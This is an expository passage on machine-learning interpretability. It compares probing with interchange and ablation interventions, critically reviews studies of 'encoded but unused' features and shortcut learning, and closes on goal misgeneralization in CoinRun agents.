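Removal can leave a network in a state that never occurs naturally. In Su and Zhang's network, the shape number is always +1 or −1, and removal sets it to 0. An interchange gives it a value from another input instead. The experimenter runs the network on a base picture and on a source picture with a different value of the cue, and copies part of the source's activations into the base run. To copy only the part along a direction u:

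h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

Running the swap in both directions can reveal a dependence that one direction misses. In the max(h₁, h₂) network, copying h₁ from a cow picture into a camel run changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network uses h₁. Copying h₁ from a camel picture into a cow run leaves the output at 1, because h₂ is still 1.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared interchange with probing in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps one list of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from a single object's token more than 90% of the time, but copying that token from a two-object picture into the model's run on a one-object picture left the answer at 1.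 Copying the summary token in the same layers did change the answer, so interchange could affect the output there. The object token's lack of effect is unsurprising in the last layer, since a standard vision transformer computes its answer from that layer's summary token alone.

In the middle layers, object tokens showed the opposite pattern. Probes recovered the count from these tokens poorly, but copying the token for an object that appeared in both pictures from one picture to the other could change the answer from 1 to 2. The small sample may partly explain the poor probe score, since the data set had 750 training pictures and each token has 768 numbers.

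### When the swap creates the effect

Interchange can also make an unused cue look used. Let h₁ equal 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let h₂ be 0 for every real picture. The output is 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂, so it is always 0 and the network does not use the cue. Now take the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The value of u·h is 1/√2 for a cow and 0 for a camel, so u decodes the cue perfectly. Swap it from a cow picture into a camel run:

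h′ = (0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The output moves from 0 to 0.5. The pictures differ only in h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the swap transfers half of that difference to h₂, which does affect the output. No picture could have produced h₂ = 0.5. Removing u by projection fails in the same way, since it turns a cow's (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and moves the output to −0.5. LEACE gives the right answer here because it edits only along the difference between the two averages, which lies along h₁.

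This is a smaller version of a network that Makelov and colleagues built to show what they call an interpretability illusion. They then reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. In their example, Mary and John went to a shop, John gave some milk to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. DAS trains a direction until swapping along it changes the answer as intended. They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each swap removed.

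| What they swapped | Inside one block of layer 8 | In the running total to which every layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction, without the part that the next weights cancel | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task, and swapping its whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Yet swapping the activation along just one direction removed nearly half of the correct answer's lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights cancels. They would expect this if the swap had worked by shifting variation from an inert direction into an active one. In the running total, the effect survived the same check.

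Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had worked on DAS themselves, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check would also reject good directions. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and applies output weights of (0, 2, 1), so that the output equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. Removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output weights cancel leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that when the input is 1 and the source input is 5, a swap along the full direction gives an output of 5, but one along the stripped direction gives only 1.8.

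That calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it, but the interchange formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the stripped direction gives 5 again, so the check does not reject the third unit. It doesn't reject the illusory direction in that network either, because stripping and rescaling that direction gives the same result. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. The check does work in the two-unit example above, where stripping (1, 1)/√2 leaves only h₂, and swapping h₂ does nothing because it is always 0.

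Wu and colleagues also note that the trained direction in the GPT-2 block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one component can matter even if it can't flip the answer by itself. That is a fair reason to measure scores as well as flipped answers.

The deeper disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about how a network distributes information. In their terms, both (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 carry the cue in the two-unit network, and their opposite effects on the output cancel for every real picture. On either description, exchanging the cow for a camel never changes the output, so the network does not use the cue.

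*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general check that compares any swap along a trained direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the two-unit network, the parts have effects of 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the whole's effect of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Across fourteen language models, DAS trained in the usual way, which rewards ever larger effects, found swaps that had much larger effects than the whole swap when both were made just before the output. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead removed most of the excess. A whole swap copies everything that differs between the two inputs, so it tests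 one cue only if the inputs differ only in that cue.

### When the cue has moved

An intervention can also fail because the cue's information has spread to other parts of the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured when this happens in image classifiers. They paired each picture with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the cue's location and replaced them with those from the copy. They scored the result by how much of the cue's effect the replacement undid:

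withdrawability = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score for the copy)

Suppose the classifier's score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water background and 5 without it. If the replacement lowers the score to 5.6, withdrawability is (8 − 5.6)/(8 − 5) = 0.8. Wang and Lu also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs' activations that still lies at the cue's location.

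Wang and Lu tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts. In 80 to 89% of cases, locality fell before withdrawability did. In 86 to 93% of cases, withdrawability dropped to a low level and stayed there for several layers, which they call lock-in. Lock-in typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. The best correction before lock-in gave 6.1 to 8.6 points more accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures than the best correction after it.

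The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", is easy to misread, because the original picture still contains the cue and the early layers have already processed it. Wang and Lu claim only that the cue's effect can no longer be undone by a replacement at the cue's own location. Replacing the entire layer would undo it completely, because the later layers would then receive exactly what they receive for the copy. For the vision transformer, part of Wang and Lu's result follows from the method, since the replacement never includes the summary token.

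Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal from the picture lowered the classifier's score, so the classifier was using every one of them. But an experimenter who intervened at a cue's location in a late layer would have found almost no effect, and might have reported the cue as unused.

### The minimum evidence for "encoded but unused"

A researcher needs at least four results to support the claim that the cow classifier encodes the animal's shape at some layer but does not use it.

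1. A probe recovers shape from that layer on pictures in which animal and ground are uncorrelated, and does much better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels.
2. Removing shape from the layer, or swapping it between pictures, does not change the output, and a fresh probe confirms that the removal worked. Removing an equal number of random directions does no less damage. The random directions should also carry about as much of the activations' variation, since a typical random direction carries very little. She should report how large an effect her test could have missed.
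3. The result holds when she removes every copy of the cue she can find, across units, locations and later layers at the same time. She should look for copies with nonlinear probes too, and swap in both directions.
4. The same procedure at the same layer does change the output for a cue that the classifier is known to use, such as the ground. Without this positive control, the output may have stayed the same because the intervention was too weak to change anything.

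Elazar and colleagues' result on phrase boundaries meets much of this standard. They compared removing phrase-boundary information with removing random directions. Part of speech serves as a positive control, since removing it by the same method at the same layer lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. But they removed only what linear probes could find in one layer, so BERT could still have used a nonlinear copy. The result is also clear only when BERT can see the word it is predicting.

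## Encoded but unused: the controlled experiments

It is hard to show that a network ignores something it encodes when nobody can list everything the input contains. Hayne and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 with four networks trained on photographs. They sorted the units in each layer into 16 groups by how selectively they responded to one class of picture and by their average activity. Probes did well on the groups that responded most selectively, either to the class or to everything else. Ablating the group that was both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. But the researchers could not identify a particular property that the networks encoded but did not use. Later experiments use artificial tasks in which the experimenter can calculate every relevant variable.

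### A pendulum's energy

Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict the motion of a frictionless pendulum. The input is the pendulum's full state (its angle θ and angular velocity ω), and the output is its state a moment later. The pendulum's energy, ½ω² − g cos θ (where g is the strength of gravity), stays constant as it swings. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

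They then tested for use with an interchange along the probe's direction, which gave one state the energy component of another state, the donor. They repeated this for many pairs of states and calculated what they call the transfer correlation:

τ = corr(change in output, donor's energy − original energy)

The "output" here is a single number taken from the network's prediction. A τ close to +1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a τ close to 0 means it has no linear relation to that energy. For next-state prediction, τ was −0.01. It was +0.97 for a small new readout trained on the same frozen activations to give the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle it reaches, which depends only on its energy.

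The results were similar for other physical systems and for Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that another group had trained to simulate fluids and related systems.

| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
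| Wave on a 32-number grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Orbiting body | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao report a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere they give −0.69 for what seems to be the same test. The pendulum's +0.97 drops to +0.17 under an estimator they describe as conservative, which is a much weaker effect but still reliably above zero.

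### Does a τ of zero mean that the network ignores energy?

A more serious problem with the next-state result is the choice of output number. According to the paper's appendix, this number is one coordinate of the predicted state. Suppose it is the angular velocity, and an experimenter replaces the entire hidden layer with the donor's. The network will then predict exactly the donor's next state, so the swap has had its full effect. But a high-energy pendulum swings fast to the left as often as to the right, so its velocity is as likely to be strongly negative as strongly positive. Across many pairs, the change in velocity is therefore uncorrelated with the change in energy, and τ is still about 0.

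A full swap makes τ equal to the ordinary correlation between the output number and the energy across the data. That correlation is close to zero for a pendulum's velocity and energy, and +1 for a readout trained to output the energy itself. The two values of τ therefore have different maximums, and a network that relied heavily on energy could also have scored −0.01. The energy of the predicted state would be a better output number, since a full swap would then give a τ of about +1.

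Liao and Cao notice that τ depends on the algebra. They propose that a conserved quantity will be inert for next-state prediction when it has no linear relation to the output coordinates. They take this as a rule about when networks use a quantity, but it also describes when their measure can't detect use. Their control has the same weakness, because they measured the effect of each swap by the slope of the same linear relation. By that measure, swapping along the energy direction had no more effect than swapping along a random one. Swapping 5 or 16 dimensions instead of one also gave slopes close to the random ones, as the algebra predicts even for a full swap.

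Duplicate copies are another difficulty. In four of the systems, the rest of the network undid 76% to 99.9% of a swap's effect within one step. Liao and Cao conclude that their positive values of τ are underestimates. By the same reasoning, their τ values of zero could also be too low.

The Poseidon-B results don't remove these doubts. At a late layer, swapping along the direction for the flow's total velocity moved the output (τ = +0.36), while swapping along the direction for kinetic energy did not (τ = −0.04). But only total velocity is a linear function of the output, so the two swaps again have different ceilings. Neither swap had much effect at the network's narrowest layer, but Poseidon-B is a U-Net, whose side connections carry information around that layer, so a swap there may have little effect no matter what it changes.

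### Does the objective decide?

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao argue that a network starts using energy as soon as the training objective rewards it. For the pendulum, though, they trained only a new readout on the network's frozen activations. Any readout that gives the turning point correctly has to use something that carries the energy. The +0.97 shows that a new readout can use the feature, but not that the original network would have learned to use energy under a different objective.

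Testing the stronger claim requires training whole networks on different objectives and comparing them. Liao and Cao did something like this for the wave. They report in the text that the network trained to predict the next state encoded the wave's energy with an R² of 0.13, while the network trained on energy reached 0.99. So changing the objective greatly changed how well the network encoded energy.

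These figures conflict with the paper's table, which gives 0.99 for the wave beside both values of τ. If the text is right, the next-state network barely encoded the energy linearly, so its τ of 0.00 does not show that it encoded the energy without using it. The text also contradicts the paper's claim that every next-state network in the table encoded its quantity with an R² of at least 0.8.

### Is ignoring energy a failure?

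Even if the pendulum network does not use energy, it may not need to, because energy adds no information once the network has the full state. Liao and Cao concede this and call next-state prediction from the full state the worst-case objective for finding a conserved quantity in use. The same objection applies to every system in their table where the network receives the full state. The results may show that a network can encode a quantity without using it, but they don't show a network failing to use information it needs.

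Energy matters more when a network has to predict many steps ahead. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, on films of a pendulum. A single frame does not show velocity, so the network has to infer it from several frames. Bao searched the activations for a quantity that stayed constant during each swing, without using any information about energy. In three trained networks, the quantity found correlated with energy at 0.967 to 0.975. Correlations reached 0.908 in untrained networks, so decodable energy is weak evidence that a network has learned any physics.

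When the trained networks predicted 50 frames without seeing new ones, the energy-like quantity drifted. Bao adjusted the activations at every step to move it back towards its starting value, which reduced the prediction error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding random quantities constant usually made the predictions much worse, but in one network 3 of 20 random quantities worked better than the energy-like one. Bao also fitted the quantity on the same films used to measure the improvement. The experiment suggests that these networks lose a little accuracy by letting energy drift, an effect that the single-step experiments can't measure.

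### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. They also tracked depth, which is the number of open brackets, and distance, which measures how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure.

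Attention brings information from earlier positions in a transformer to the current one, giving each earlier position a share of a total of 1. At a closing bracket, the second layer gave the matching opening bracket a share of about 0.98 or more. Masking that one connection lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, from almost perfect to almost zero. Masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

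Sharma and colleagues compared this with removing the directions that their distance probe relied on. The activations had 64 dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy change, probe's directions | Accuracy change, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing up to 8 dimensions had almost no effect, but removing 16 or more did hurt. Removing up to 8 random dimensions did serious damage. The distance probe was poor. Its predictions correlated with the true distance at only 0.35, and its R² was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. Depth is a better candidate for an encoded but unused variable. On harder versions of the task, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89, and removing it did not reduce accuracy.

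But the removal method fails a positive control. The network certainly uses the top of the stack, and a probe recovered it from the same activations with 100% accuracy, yet removing that probe's directions had a much smaller effect than masking the connection. A likely reason is that the probes read the activations at the end of the last layer, after attention has already fetched the opening bracket, so a removal there would come too late to disrupt the search for it.

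In another experiment that supports this explanation, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the numbers that the second layer uses to compute its attention. Removing 8 dimensions reduced the share on the correct bracket by 0.778. They conclude that attention probably uses the directions they had decoded. They don't report a random control for this test, so part of the drop could be general damage. Still, the result weakens the case that the network leaves depth and distance unused.

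The redundancy objection also applies here. If the network encodes which bracket to close, it doesn't need the depth to predict the closing bracket. Depth helps with other predictions in the same strings, because a string can end only at depth zero and the next symbol at the maximum depth must be a closing bracket. The accuracy score covered only closing brackets, so it would have missed those uses.

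*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes could recover many task variables, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones. Replacing one of the network's whole internal states with a donor's destroyed 43 to 56% of valid paths. The states therefore matter, but the experiment does not show whether the network ignores the variables or has other copies of them.

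### Counting: the same information in different places

Huang and Chang studied a transformer that counted perfectly. The variable here is the count, which is also the answer, so the network can't answer correctly without it. The question is which copies of the count the answer depends on.

A probe could recover the count from the summary token more than 90% of the time by the middle layers, but swapping that token between pictures changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the summary token in the middle layers. If so, the other tokens can correct a swapped count before it reaches the output. The network does use the count, but gets it from somewhere other than the early copy in the summary token.

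Further swaps help explain why object tokens in the middle layers had strong effects despite poor probe scores. When Huang and Chang copied an object's token from a picture of three objects into the run on a picture of that object alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The token seems to carry a rough signal that other objects are present. That signal can change the answer, but it may be too imprecise for a probe to recover the exact count from 1 to 10.

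These results come from one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures. They show that information can be decodable at a given place in a network without having a causal effect there, but not that the network leaves the count unused.

### Language models during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a variable becomes readable and when it starts to affect the answer. Xun tested six models from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and Xun tested each one at eight stages on four kinds of simple task.

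The scores are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xun computed AUROC for the probe and for the model's own preference for the answer. To test for causal effects, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the answer score with the changes from random directions of the same length. The last column below gives that comparison in standard deviations. Xun treats anything between −2 and +2 as no effect.

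| Training step, 12-billion-parameter model | Probe | Model's own answer | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 8,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 32,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 143,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Across all six models, the direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. Four of the other five effects were negative, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. At the final stage, the direction had no clear effect in any model, although according to the subtitle, representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". That claim about order rests on 11 of the 192 combinations of model, stage and task.

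The intervention was also weak evidence that the models did not use the cue. Xun added a direction rather than removing one, and an answer can depend on a variable even if pushing along one direction leaves the answer unchanged. The largest effect on the answer score was 0.016. In the two biggest models, random directions typically had effects of about 0.03, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as 0.016 in them. The push also had a fixed length of 1, while the activations' usual size along the direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 in the largest model. The push was therefore about 26 times the usual size at the start and less than half of it at the end, although Xun found that varying the strength made no difference where the effect was null.

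The gap between the first two columns of scores is more convincing evidence, and it doesn't depend on the intervention. At step 1,000, the activations contained the information needed to answer almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were close to chance. The redundancy objection does not apply, because the model would have done better if it had used that information. Xun did not test an untrained model, so it is unclear whether training put the information there. Most of the gap had closed by the end of training, so on these tasks the model was mainly slow to start using the information. Whether the same is true of larger models trained for longer needs separate evidence.

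### Twelve networks and a shortcut

The redundancy objection also does not apply when conditions change so that the encoded feature is the only reliable one. Liao and Cao tested this case by training twelve networks on a task that contained a shortcut. In all twelve, a probe recovered the feature that the task really depended on with an R² of 1.00. Yet six of the networks had an accuracy of only 0.14 on out-of-distribution data, while the other six scored 1.00.

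Each network's deployment gap is τ for an output that depends on the feature minus τ for the ordinary output. The gap was about −0.13 in the networks that failed and +0.66 in those that succeeded, and across all twelve it correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at r = +0.97. But the networks form two tight clusters of six, and any measure that separates two such clusters will produce a correlation close to 1. The result is therefore closer to a single comparison between two groups than to twelve independent predictions, and it doesn't show that the gap could rank networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

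It is also unclear what the gap measured. In the pendulum experiment, a new readout could use the encoded feature whether or not the original network did. The same procedure should have given the six failing networks a clearly positive τ for the feature, since they encoded it perfectly. Their gap was negative, which suggests that this test used the networks' own answers rather than a new readout. But Liao and Cao do not describe the procedure, the shortcut, or how they trained the two groups.

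The failures are the stronger evidence. If the probe's R² of 1.00 holds on data where the shortcut and the feature disagree, six networks encoded the information they needed and still gave wrong answers. If the probe was tested only where the two agree, it may have been decoding the shortcut instead of the feature.

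## Shortcuts: which of several predictive cues a network comes to rely on

Liao and Cao don't explain why six of their twelve networks came to rely on the shortcut. To study how networks come to rely on shortcuts, other researchers have built training data in which several cues predict the label, and controlled how well each cue predicts it.

In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from noise-fitting by where each fails. A network that fits noise, for instance by memorizing a smudge on each training photograph, does well on those photographs but fails on held-out ones from the same source. A shortcut such as grass works on both sets and fails only when conditions change, while a legitimate cue such as body shape still works after the change. More photographs from the same pastures would therefore reduce noise-fitting, but the network would still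 rely on the shortcut.

### Predictivity and availability

A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct answer in the training data. Its availability is how easily a given network can extract it. Hermann and colleagues varied the two independently. They gave each example a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue, each of which tended to have the same sign as the label. A cue's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched. The core cue's predictivity was always 0.9, and the shortcut's was the same or lower. The network received the two cues only as part of a list of 100 numbers:

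x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core cues, w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c set how large each cue appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how often it is right.

"Shortcut" has a slightly different meaning in this experiment, because the shortcut cue stays informative. Relying on it is an error only beyond what the optimal classifier does, so Hermann and colleagues measured:

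shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance runs from −1 for a classifier that follows only the core cue to +1 for one that follows only the shortcut. It was calculated from the classifier's predictions on 900 test inputs that covered the possible combinations of the two cues, including those where the cues disagreed.

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network in the paper had a bias of 0.53. The bias increased with the number of layers, while networks without nonlinear units had little bias.

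Some of these amplifications made the shortcut up to 64 times as large as the core cue, but much smaller differences mattered in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle, even when the circle's colour was the less predictive cue.

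They found the same tendency in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again, so part of the background's influence comes from how much of the picture it fills.

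### Availability before training

Experimenters can set the size of an artificial cue, but they have to measure how available a natural cue is to the network. Hermann and Lampinen estimated availability with little compute by testing how well a linear decoder could recover the cue from the network before training. In two untrained image networks, a picture's colour was the easiest to decode, followed by its shape and then its texture.

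They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties always went together, so that each predicted the label perfectly. When colour and shape were paired, the trained network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were paired, it encoded shape better than texture. In both cases, the trained network better encoded the property that had been more decodable before training.

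These picture experiments measured which cues the networks encoded, not which ones their answers depended on. The same paper tested use in an experiment with strings of ones and zeros, where the networks relied on an easy cue over a harder but more reliable one. As in the picture experiments, the favored cue was easier to decode from the untrained network.

Shape had more influence than texture in these pictures, although ImageNet-trained networks usually classify Geirhos and colleagues' conflict pictures by texture. The two tests differ, but the reversal suggests that a cue's availability depends on the combination of network and pictures, so we can't rank kinds of cue by availability in general.

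The losing property predicted the label perfectly, yet at some layers it was harder to decode after training than before. The same was true of irrelevant properties. Competition between cues can therefore weaken the encoding of the losing cue as well as its effect on the answer.

### What a training step on one picture does to another

The neural tangent kernel is a mathematical tool for working out which cues a network learns first. For any two pictures, it measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. Two pictures of cows on grass typically have a high value, because raising the "cow" score for one also raises it for the other.

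For a given set of pictures, mathematicians can break the kernel into patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each pattern assigns a score to every picture, and training learns it at its own speed, which depends on a number called its eigenvalue, λ. For a very wide network trained to minimize squared error, the error left along one pattern after time t is:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose "grass or sand" has an eigenvalue of 10 and "cow-shaped or camel-shaped" has an eigenvalue of 1. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the first pattern, it has removed only 37% of the error along the second.

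Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to explain why nonlinear networks favour available cues. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a change in the size of each cue. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the theory predicts a bias towards the more available cue whenever:

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a₁ is the availability of the more available cue, a₂ is the availability of the other, and each μ increases with the cue's predictivity. A core cue with a predictivity of 0.9 has a μ of 1.28. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a μ of 1.04, so it needs to be only 1.24 times as available as the core cue for the network to rely on it instead. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 has a μ of 0.25 and needs to be about 5 times as available.

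The theory rests on strong assumptions. The network is fully connected, has a single hidden layer and is wide enough for the kernel to describe its training. The cues enter along perpendicular directions, and the examples of each class lie very close to their average. The proof also replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The paper describes shortcut bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a much broader claim than the theorem supports.

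The matching theorem for linear networks, which predicts no bias, depends heavily on the assumption of tight classes. Under that assumption the linear kernel has only one pattern. Changing the size of a cue then multiplies the whole output by a constant, which does not affect the sensitivity measure.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped this assumption and found that shortcuts can dominate linear networks too. In their account, the shortcut wins because most training pictures share it. When the groups of pictures lie along perpendicular directions, each group's final weight in the network is:

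w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the pictures, m is the length of its average and v is the overall spread of the pictures around their averages. Suppose that 95% of the pictures belong to a group that carries the shortcut and 5% to a group that doesn't, with m = 1 for both. If v is 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. If v is 0.001, they are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. So imbalance in the data gives the shortcut a lasting advantage only if the pictures vary enough around their averages.

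This result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two papers use different standards. In the linear case, the problem comes mostly from the training data. The formula gives the best linear fit to those data, and Hermann and colleagues count a network that reaches that optimum as unbiased, even if it does badly on beach images.

Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. The shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's fast-learned patterns than the correct labels did. But they had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result supports the theory less strongly than if they had named the shortcuts in advance.

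The kernel account can explain why a network fails to use a cue that it encodes, but not why Hermann and Lampinen's networks partly lost cues during training. If a network is wide enough for its kernel to stay fixed, training barely changes its hidden activations, so every cue stays about as decodable as it was at the start.

### Changing how reliable a cue is

Predictivity can also change during training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over each photograph of one of ten kinds of object. They varied the probability that the texture matched the object, which they call cue precision and which is the same as predictivity. A probability of 0.10 is chance, so at that level the texture carries no information about the label.

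One experiment used seven fixed representations of the pictures, six from pretrained networks and one consisting of the raw pixels, and trained only a readout on each. The readouts were then tested on conflict pictures, whose texture came from a different kind of object than the one shown.

| Training pictures for the readout | Named the object in conflict pictures | Named the texture in conflict pictures | Named the object with the texture removed |
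|---|---|---|---|
| Texture matches at chance (0.10) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| Texture matches 75% of the time | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| Texture always matches | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| Texture always matches, pictures degraded | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

This is unusually clear evidence of a gap between encoding and use. The frozen activations were the same in every condition, and the first row shows that a readout could recover the object from them far more often than chance. A readout trained when texture always predicted the label mostly did not use that information, though it still identified the object 35.6% of the time once the texture was gone, against 10% by chance. The last row shows that degrading the pictures does not fix this if the texture still predicts the label.

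Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. Networks named the object in 30.5% of conflict pictures after a first stage in which textures matched at chance, and in 8.8% after a first stage in which textures matched 75% of the time. The second stage used pictures in which the texture was a strong shortcut. One pass through these pictures lowered the first group's rate from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture in every conflict picture.

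The paper emphasizes early training, but these results suggest that the most recent training matters more. Good early training delayed reliance on the shortcut but didn't prevent it. The accuracy figures don't show whether the second stage removed information about the object from the activations or only changed how later layers used those activations.

### The agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right led to the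 same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The network could have failed to encode the coin or failed to use it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence of encoding, from a different network trained on an earlier version of the game. The study sorted the activations of one layer into 16 directions, and one responded most strongly to coins. Once, the network's estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% when a curved yellow-brown shape appeared next to a wall, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin. But this network, too, had only seen coins at the end of a level, so the direction may represent "coin at the end" and respond much less to a coin elsewhere.

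Langosco and colleagues tested which cues their own agent used. The agent has a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that selects the next move. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the character to the right, through the wall, all 114 times. The critic had therefore learned a shortcut based on the wall, while the actor had learned one based on direction.

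The coin still had some effect on what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports a similarly small effect. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent, apparently intended to show how often an agent touches the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The study also shows the standard agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

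If those small differences are real, the agent uses the coin a little and therefore encodes it in some form. The coin is then best described as an underused cue. It is still unclear how well the agent encodes a coin in an unusual place. Finding out would require training a probe on the original, frozen agent, using levels with randomly placed coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use the coin. But these agents learned from different data from the start, so their success doesn't show what the original agent encoded.

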